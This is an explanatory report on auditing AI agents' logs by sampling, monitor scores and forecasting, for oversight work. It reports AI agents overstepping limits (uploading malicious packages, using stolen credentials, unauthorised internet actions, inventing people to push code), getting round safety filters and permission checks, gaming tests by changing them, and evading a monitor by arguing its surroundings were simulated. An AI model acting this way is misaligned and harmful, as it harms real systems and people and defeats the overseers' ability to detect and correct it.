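A sampled audit happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first payment to an invented supplier and may not prevent the second. If each bad payment has a 1 in 35 chance of review, the first one a reviewer sees will be, on average, about the 35th. For permission changes it will be the second, and for reads the 311th. A firm should ask how many violations of each kind it could survive before a reviewer sees one.

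Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident that shows how quickly an agent can cause harm. In these tests, a model had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

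Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. A weekly or daily sample would have been too late to stop the upload. Closing the internet connection or checking each action before it ran might have stopped it.

### Rates that developers and testers have measured

The tables above use invented violation rates, but a few organisations have searched whole collections of agent runs for serious misbehaviour and published the counts. We can use those counts to estimate what a random sample would have found.

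AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, but most were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the count overstates the number of separate problems.

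A random sample of 12 of the 122 runs would have had a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10 affected runs. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read 31 runs. An auditor who sampled single actions instead of runs would have needed far more of them, because unauthorised actions must have made up a much smaller share of all actions than affected runs did of all runs.

Dividing the runs by model would have helped a lot. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, so a random sample of 12 of them would have had a 96% chance of including at least one affected run. An auditor who focused on another model, expecting the trouble there, would have done worse than one who used no strata. The five remaining models had no incidents in 44 runs, which is compatible with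 a rate of up to 6.6% in future runs under the same conditions.

AISI's security team discovered the unauthorised behaviour from network traffic, not by sampling. The team noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within an hour and then had all 122 runs reviewed. The behaviour had begun three days before the team noticed the traffic.

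Anthropic's July search covered a much larger collection, 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In August the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents, now in seven runs, and no others as serious.

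Developers also publish figures from monitoring agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic gave the same figure for attempts by an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, to get around safety filters or network restrictions.

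| Collection | Affected | Chance that a random 500 would include a case | Random sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the UK cybersecurity test | 10 of 122 | Certain, since there are fewer than 500 | 31 |
| Monitored completions of Mythos 5.1 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Under 5% | More than 29,956 |
| Runs in the July search | 6 of 141,006 | 2.1% | About 55,400 |
| Transcripts in the wider search | 7 of 481 million | 0.0007% | About 167 million |

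Reading 55,400 runs by hand would take too long, since each of the seven affected runs contained 10 to 34 hours of work by the model. Automated search is the only practical way to find individual cases of misbehaviour this rare.

None of these figures gives the rate for an agent that pays invoices. In the cybersecurity tests, the agents had instructions to break into computers, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. Some tasks in the UK test appeared impossible to solve as intended, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other routes. The figures for ordinary use are closer to the office agent's situation, but they come from the company that sells the models.

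The counts are also more likely to be too low than too high, except perhaps in the UK test, where people and software went through every run. A search finds only what it can recognise in the transcripts it covers. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, it found that the monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model had argued at length that its surroundings were simulated. "Fewer than 0.01%" therefore describes what the monitoring caught and isn't an upper limit on the true rate.

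### Forecasting from near misses

A reviewer's verdict is yes or no, so a sample with no violations looks the same whether the agent was nowhere near breaking a rule or came close several times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a test. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test produced no bad responses, this probability may be one in a million for most prompts and one in a hundred for a few.

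The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw a test set of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, either by generating many responses or, for one specific sentence, by calculating its probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises, and keep the ten highest scores.
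4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Then extend the line to prompts rarer than any in the test.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score of the one-in-n prompt, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the far end of the curve takes one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

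Suppose, for example, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or to 0.75 times its earlier value. If the line continues, −ln p is multiplied by 0.75 again for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The one-in-10,000 prompt would then have an elicitation probability of 0.56%, and the one-in-100,000 prompt about 2.1%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably not elicit the behavior, but under this forecast, someone who sends 100,000 prompts is likely to include one that elicits it about 2% of the time.

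Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For the most effective prompt in a large set, they compared the forecast elicitation probability with the actual one. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and since most forecasts were much closer than that, some must have missed by far more.

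A second experiment used 100,000 generated sets of standing instructions for an assistant and measured how often each led the model to choose an answer that sought power, protected the model from shutdown or copied it elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

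The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption would fail if someone studied the model's refusals and adapted, or if customers started using the model for new work. The ten highest scores also vary by chance from one test set to another, and a test set may be too small to include the region where the line is straight. The largest forecasts in the experiments covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, while a deployed model may receive billions.

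To apply this to the office agent, the auditor would need more than its log, which records only one outcome for each situation. The auditor would have to put a copy of the agent back into the same situation, with simulated accounts, and run it perhaps a hundred times. Anthropic did something similar with the transcripts of its incidents. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When the researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns. A reviewer who read only the original transcript could have concluded that the model reliably stops.

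A forecast of this kind is about what the agent might do in the future. It can give a company good reason to restrict an agent that has passed every audit, but it can't show whether last week's log contains a violation.

### The danger of false comfort

There is a reasonable case against using random samples for rare violations at all. If the log contained ten serious violations, an equal-chance sample of 500 actions would miss all of them 95% of the time. A manager who reads that people reviewed 500 random actions and found no serious violation may then give the agent wider permissions. A firm with no audit at least knows that it hasn't checked. Passing other kinds of checks has also proved weak evidence of safety. Anthropic writes that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its four incidents.

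The usual reply is that an auditor who states an upper limit claims only what the sample has shown. By reporting "no serious violation in 500 reviews, and up to 595 in the log at 95% confidence", the auditor has told the manager that the log might contain hundreds. The sample has also ruled out thousands at that confidence level, which the manager could not have done without an audit.

This is a good answer if the limit reaches the people who make the decision, but it is easily left out before then. A limit of 0.6% also sounds much safer than a limit of 595 violations, although they are the same result. The auditor should therefore state the limit as a number of violations, in the same sentence as the finding, and compare it with the number the firm has said it could tolerate. If the limit is higher, the auditor should conclude that the sample was too small to answer the question.

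An auditor could report the result of the office agent's stratified sample this way: "Reviewers found no serious violations in the 500 actions they read, but we cannot say that there were none in the week's log. It could contain up to 924 serious violations if reviewers recognise every one they read, or up to about 1,540 if they recognise 60%."

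## Directing part of the sample to suspicious actions

With 500 reviews a week, an auditor can find more violations by reading the actions that a monitor rates as suspicious. The auditor still has to review some randomly chosen low-scoring actions to learn what the monitor misses. A combined design does both by treating bands of the monitor's score as strata and sampling them at very different rates.

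### Strata by suspicion score

Suppose the office agent's log contains 20 violations among its 100,000 actions. A monitor scores every action from 0 to 100, and the firm treats a score of 50 or more as a flag. The monitor flags 14 of the 20 violations (70%) and 1% of the harmless actions, which makes about 1,014 flagged actions and 98,986 unflagged. The auditor reads every action in the highest score band, a large share of the middle band and a small random share of the lowest.

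| Score | Actions | Violations (unknown to the auditor) | Reviewed | Weight | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 1 | 8 |
| 50 to 89 | 914 | 6 | 200 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 0 to 49 | 98,986 | 6 | 200 | 495 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20 | 500 | | 9.3 |

An equal-chance sample of 500 would find 0.1 violations on average, so the combined design finds about 90 times as many. Every action still has a known chance of selection, so the auditor can use the weights to estimate the total number of violations, but the estimate varies widely between draws. In nearly 99% of draws, the reviews in the lowest band find no violations and the estimate averages 14. In the other 1.2%, they find at least one, and the estimate exceeds 500 because each violation found in that band counts as 495.

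The auditor can combine these bands with other strata, for example by reading all 100 permission changes whatever their scores. The firm has to freeze the scores before anyone generates the seed, because rescoring would move actions between bands. The draw record should include the scores, the monitor's version and the band boundaries.

The method works better when the target is more common. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes how the Reserve Bank of Australia checks a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in its records of talks with firms. Only 7% of paragraphs score above 0.9, so a simple random sample of 600 would contain about 42. The researchers simulated drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands instead and weighting the results. Over 1,000 repeats, the variance of the estimated recall (the share of wage paragraphs that the model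 finds) was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random samples. Few low-scoring paragraphs in that simulation were about wages. Violations in the office log are hundreds of times rarer than wage paragraphs, and 30% of them have low scores.

### What a review of alerts leaves out

A firm that reviews only flagged actions can measure what share of the flags are right, here 14 in 1,014, or 1.4%, but it can't estimate how many violations the monitor misses. The reviewers would see the same flags if the log contained 600 missed violations instead of six.

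Reviewing 300 randomly chosen flags finds about four violations on average, compared with 0.06 in a simple random sample of 300 actions. But if the firm also reviews 300 random unflagged actions and finds no violations, the log could still contain up to about 980 missed violations at 95% confidence. Without a monitor, the limit after 300 clean reviews from the whole log would be about 990. The monitor makes violations much easier to find but adds very little assurance that few are left. Even if reviewers read all 1,014 flags and confirm the 14 violations, the monitor might be catching 70% of violations or fewer than 2%.

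The next table shows the trade-off for a budget of 500, with the flagged actions chosen at random.

| Flagged actions reviewed | Unflagged actions reviewed | Violations found, on average | Missed violations that a clean unflagged sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 6.9 | No limit |
| 300 | 200 | 4.2 | About 1,470 |
| 200 | 300 | 2.8 | About 980 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.03 | About 590 |

Even when all 500 reviews go to unflagged actions, the limit is about 590, so a firm that mainly wants to find violations loses little by favouring flagged actions. It should still keep some reviews for unflagged actions, because those reviews can reveal a serious failure of the monitor. If 1% of the unflagged actions broke a rule that the monitor doesn't recognise, 200 random reviews would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

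### A threshold that adjusts to the findings

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns the combined design into an algorithm for checking an AI system's decisions one at a time, before anyone relies on them. Each decision has a confidence score, the reverse of a suspicion score. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. The algorithm adjusts the threshold to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target.

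Suppose the target is 10%, the spot-check probability is 2%, and the step size, which controls how far the threshold moves, is 0.005. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises by 0.005 × (1 − 0.02 − 0.10)/0.02, or 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expert reviews many more decisions. If the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls by 0.0005. The rise is much larger because an error found in a 2% spot check represents about 50 errors.

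The guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, but it is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check probability) / expected number of errors

which is 250 divided by the number of errors in this example. With 2,500 errors, the share is within 10 percentage points of the target. With the office agent's 20 violations, the bound is 12.5, which means nothing for a share that can't exceed 1. In the two safety tests that Gibbs and colleagues ran, 30% and 21% of the responses were errors.

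They also offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, and its guarantee holds when errors are rare. But the office firm could meet a target of 0.1% without reviewing anything, because the 20 violations are only 0.02% of the log. Both versions assume that the expert is always right.

### Finding the first violation sooner

A monitor usually looks for kinds of violation that someone has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares two groups of agent runs to find violations that nobody has described. A language model summarises each action in two lines, leaving out task-specific details. The program places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together. It gives priority to actions from areas that are crowded in one group and sparse in the other, while spreading its choices across the map. People read the actions in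 that order and decide which are violations.

The largest test used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared about 26,000 actions by GPT-5 on these tasks with about 7,000 on the original, solvable versions. Clear cheating, such as changing a test, made up 1.1% of the actions on the impossible tasks. Over ten repeats, each using a random half of the actions, the first case of cheating appeared 4th on average in Hodoscope's order and 91st in random order. When the researchers switched off the comparison between groups, it appeared 62nd. In two other collections, the first case appeared 1st instead of 6th in one, and 3rd instead of 29th in the other.

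Hodoscope also led the researchers to a flaw in Commit0, another programming test. Agents could copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

These conditions were favourable because the misbehaviour was concentrated in one group and made up about 1% or more of that group's actions. The office agent's violations, by comparison, make up 0.02% of its log. The advantage shrinks if both groups misbehave equally often, and Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The rank of the first case also cannot be used to estimate how many others there are.

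The office firm could compare the week after a model update with the week before. The auditor could keep the estimate valid by putting the 50 highest-ranked actions in a separate stratum, reading them all, and drawing randomly from the rest.

### When the score misses the violations

An uninformative score can make a directed sample worse than a uniform one. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows this for model training, where the auditor samples training steps instead of an agent's actions. A client pays a provider to train a language model further on the client's data and wants to check that the provider did the agreed work. The provider records the model's error and the size of the change at each step, then seals the records. The auditor checks a step by recomputing it. To choose which steps to check, the auditor scores each one by how unusual its numbers are. The top 15% form a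 high-risk stratum that receives about 80% of the checks, and the other checks are drawn at random from the remaining steps.

The researchers planted faults in training runs of 100 steps. In some runs they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model. In another they skipped the update. They then calculated how many steps an auditor would have to select for at least a 90% chance of including a faulty one.

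| Planted faults | Faults in the high-risk stratum | Steps to select, stratified | Steps to select, uniform | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong learning rates | 2 | 12 | 37 | −49% |
| 10 wrong learning rates | 5 | 6 | 20 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 46 | 37 | +38% |

In the last row, the first 15 checks cover the entire high-risk stratum and find nothing, which leaves 31 checks for the other 85 steps. With a budget of only four checks, rounding would assign all of them to the high-risk stratum, and the auditor could never select a skipped update. An auditor who sets the allocation in percentages should confirm how many checks each stratum gets after rounding.

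The researchers chose these budgets knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. An auditor who expected wrong learning rates and selected 12 steps would have had only an 11% chance of including one of the five skipped updates, compared with 48% for a uniform sample of 12. In longer runs with a larger model, the top 15% of the ranking contained nine of 15 wrong learning rates but only one of 15 skipped updates, fewer than the average for a random ranking.

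Xia and colleagues measured the audit times on one honest training run, so the savings may differ on other runs. The provider also supplies the numbers used to calculate the score and could report false ones that look normal. Recomputing a step would reveal a false number, but only if the auditor selected that step.

### Using rules to decide what a model reads

Selection can also reduce the cost of automated review, which depends mostly on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a language model processes. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use simple rules to choose which actions the model examines. They tested the method on 149 recorded agent runs, 81 of them unsafe.

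| What the model examines | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules saved 69% of the tokens and lowered the detection rate by 8.7 percentage points. The drop in false alarms is less certain, because on a separate validation set tuning doubled them, from 12.1% to 24.2% of safe runs. The detection rates also depend on refusals, because the model's provider sometimes refused to process a run and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. For the tuned rules, 14 of the 59 detections came only from refusals. If refusals are not counted, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for the tuned rules and 64.2% for reviewing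 every action.

The model detected ten unsafe runs only when it examined every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that led to detection. A firm using such rules wouldn't learn about these misses unless it also reviewed a random share of the skipped actions.

### Choosing the next review from earlier findings

An ordinary interval assumes that the auditor fixed the selection chances before seeing any results, so it isn't valid if reviewers respond to a bad payment by reading more payments to the same supplier. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that arbitrarily chosen cases can't be used to test a system's average performance.

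An auditor who recalculates the interval after every review and stops when it looks decisive also risks being misled by luck, because each check is another chance for error. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits and checked the interval after each of 3,000 agent runs. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

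Recorded probabilities solve the selection problem. Before each draw, a program sets the next action's chance of review, using the monitor's score and all earlier findings. It records that chance and never lets it fall below a fixed minimum. Let *g* be the monitor's estimate of the probability that the action is a violation, π the recorded chance of review, and *y* the reviewer's verdict, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The action then contributes

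- *g*, if nobody reviews it
- *g* + (*y* − *g*)/π, if somebody does

and the average contribution estimates the violation rate. For a payment with *g* = 0.02 and π = 0.1, the contribution is 0.02 without a review, −0.18 if a reviewer finds it harmless and 9.82 if it is a violation. Averaged over the chance of review, a harmless payment contributes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.18), which is 0, and a violation contributes 1. This works even if *g* is badly wrong, provided the reviewer's verdict is right. A poor *g* only makes the estimate more variable.

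*Anytime-valid* methods give results that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Many resemble a series of bets. Suppose the auditor draws actions with equal chances and wants to test the claim that at most 1% of actions are violations. The auditor starts with imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 for each harmless action and by 5 for each violation. If the claim is true, the capital can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If three of the first 40 reviewed actions are violations, the capital is 5³ × (0.95/0.99)³⁷, or about 27, so the auditor can reject the claim immediately.

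Testing every possible rate this way and keeping those that the bets haven't rejected gives a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals, one after each review. There is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, they all did in 99.5% of the audits, but the final interval was wider on average than the ordinary one.

Combining the two methods can reduce the number of human reviews needed. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send more items for human review where language models' ratings leave the human verdict most uncertain. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.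 That interval would be too wide to be useful for estimating a violation rate of 0.02%.

Betting methods also don't reduce the number of clean reviews an auditor needs from an equal-chance sample. The fastest way to show that violations make up less than 1% of a log is to bet all the capital on each next action being harmless. A single violation would reduce the capital to zero, but each clean review multiplies it by 1/0.99. It passes 20 after 299 clean reviews, the same number that a fixed sample size requires.

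The guarantee that Ameur and colleagues prove applies to a single unchanging agent on independently drawn tasks, while a week's log is a fixed list. The auditor can return each action to the list after drawing it and reuse the verdict if it comes up again, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) does with test questions. The auditor can instead use a method built for fixed lists. *RiLACS* (2021) provides one for election audits, in which officials draw ballots without replacement and may keep drawing without exceeding the risk limit.

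If the agent changes, the auditor needs an upper bound on its current rate of violations. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates an anytime-valid upper bound from items drawn at random in a recent window, and adjusts the number of items according to the evidence of change and the budget. The office firm could require approval for all payments whenever this bound exceeded 1%.

Zhou and colleagues test the claim that no sizeable group of cases has a failure rate above a set limit, rather than a claim about the average rate. After every result, the auditor may choose a new group, such as payments to one supplier, but must draw cases randomly within it. If the claim is true, no way of choosing groups makes the auditor's bets against it profitable on average. In some of their experiments, about 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion. Failing to find a group above the limit doesn't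 show that none exists, unless the auditor's search would eventually have found one.

### Scoring everything by machine

Some companies argue that automated scoring makes sampling unnecessary. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, written for Splunk, Lacey says that teams typically evaluate 10% of their AI traffic or less, and that such a sample "will almost never land on the run that matters". He recommends scoring all traffic with Luna-2, a family of small models that he says costs about 97% less than using the largest models as judges. Splunk sells Luna-2, and Lacey gives no error rates for it.

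Lacey is right that small samples miss rare events, but he overstates the case against a 10% sample, which would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the office agent's 20 violations. His argument is much stronger against a sample of 500, which would have about a 10% chance. But he is comparing machine scoring of some traffic with machine scoring of all of it. A firm that scores every action by machine can still have people read a random sample, and it has three reasons to do so.

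Scoring everything doesn't help with violations that the model misses. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the official solution in a project's history. The model labelled it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. Adding examples of cheating to the instructions improved detection for some weaker monitors but reduced it for a stronger one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The firm therefore needs new human labels after each change to its monitor.

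Automated judges may be particularly weak on long sessions. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

A monitor can also share blind spots with the agent or with other monitors. Adding a second monitor helps little if both miss the same violations. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that different language models often make highly correlated errors. A random draw doesn't depend on what any model flags as suspicious, although the people reading the sample have blind spots too.

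Even with accurate scoring, reviewing the 1,014 flags would take 85 hours at five minutes each, and 1,000 of them are false. If the firm lowers the threshold so that the monitor catches 90% of violations but falsely flags 2% of harmless actions, the monitor will flag about 2,018 actions. Reviewers who check 300 randomly chosen flags would then find 2.7 violations on average instead of 4.1. Checking the highest-scoring flags first would reduce this loss, but only if violations tend to score higher than false alarms.

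Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) similarly conclude in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection when people with limited time must check the AI's flags. In their economic model of a regulator and a firm that adapts to enforcement, a partial investment in monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and, when the flags exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

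Before paying for full automated scoring, the office firm could have people read 200 randomly chosen actions that the product had passed. If they found no violations, up to about 1.5% of all the actions the product passed could still contain them.
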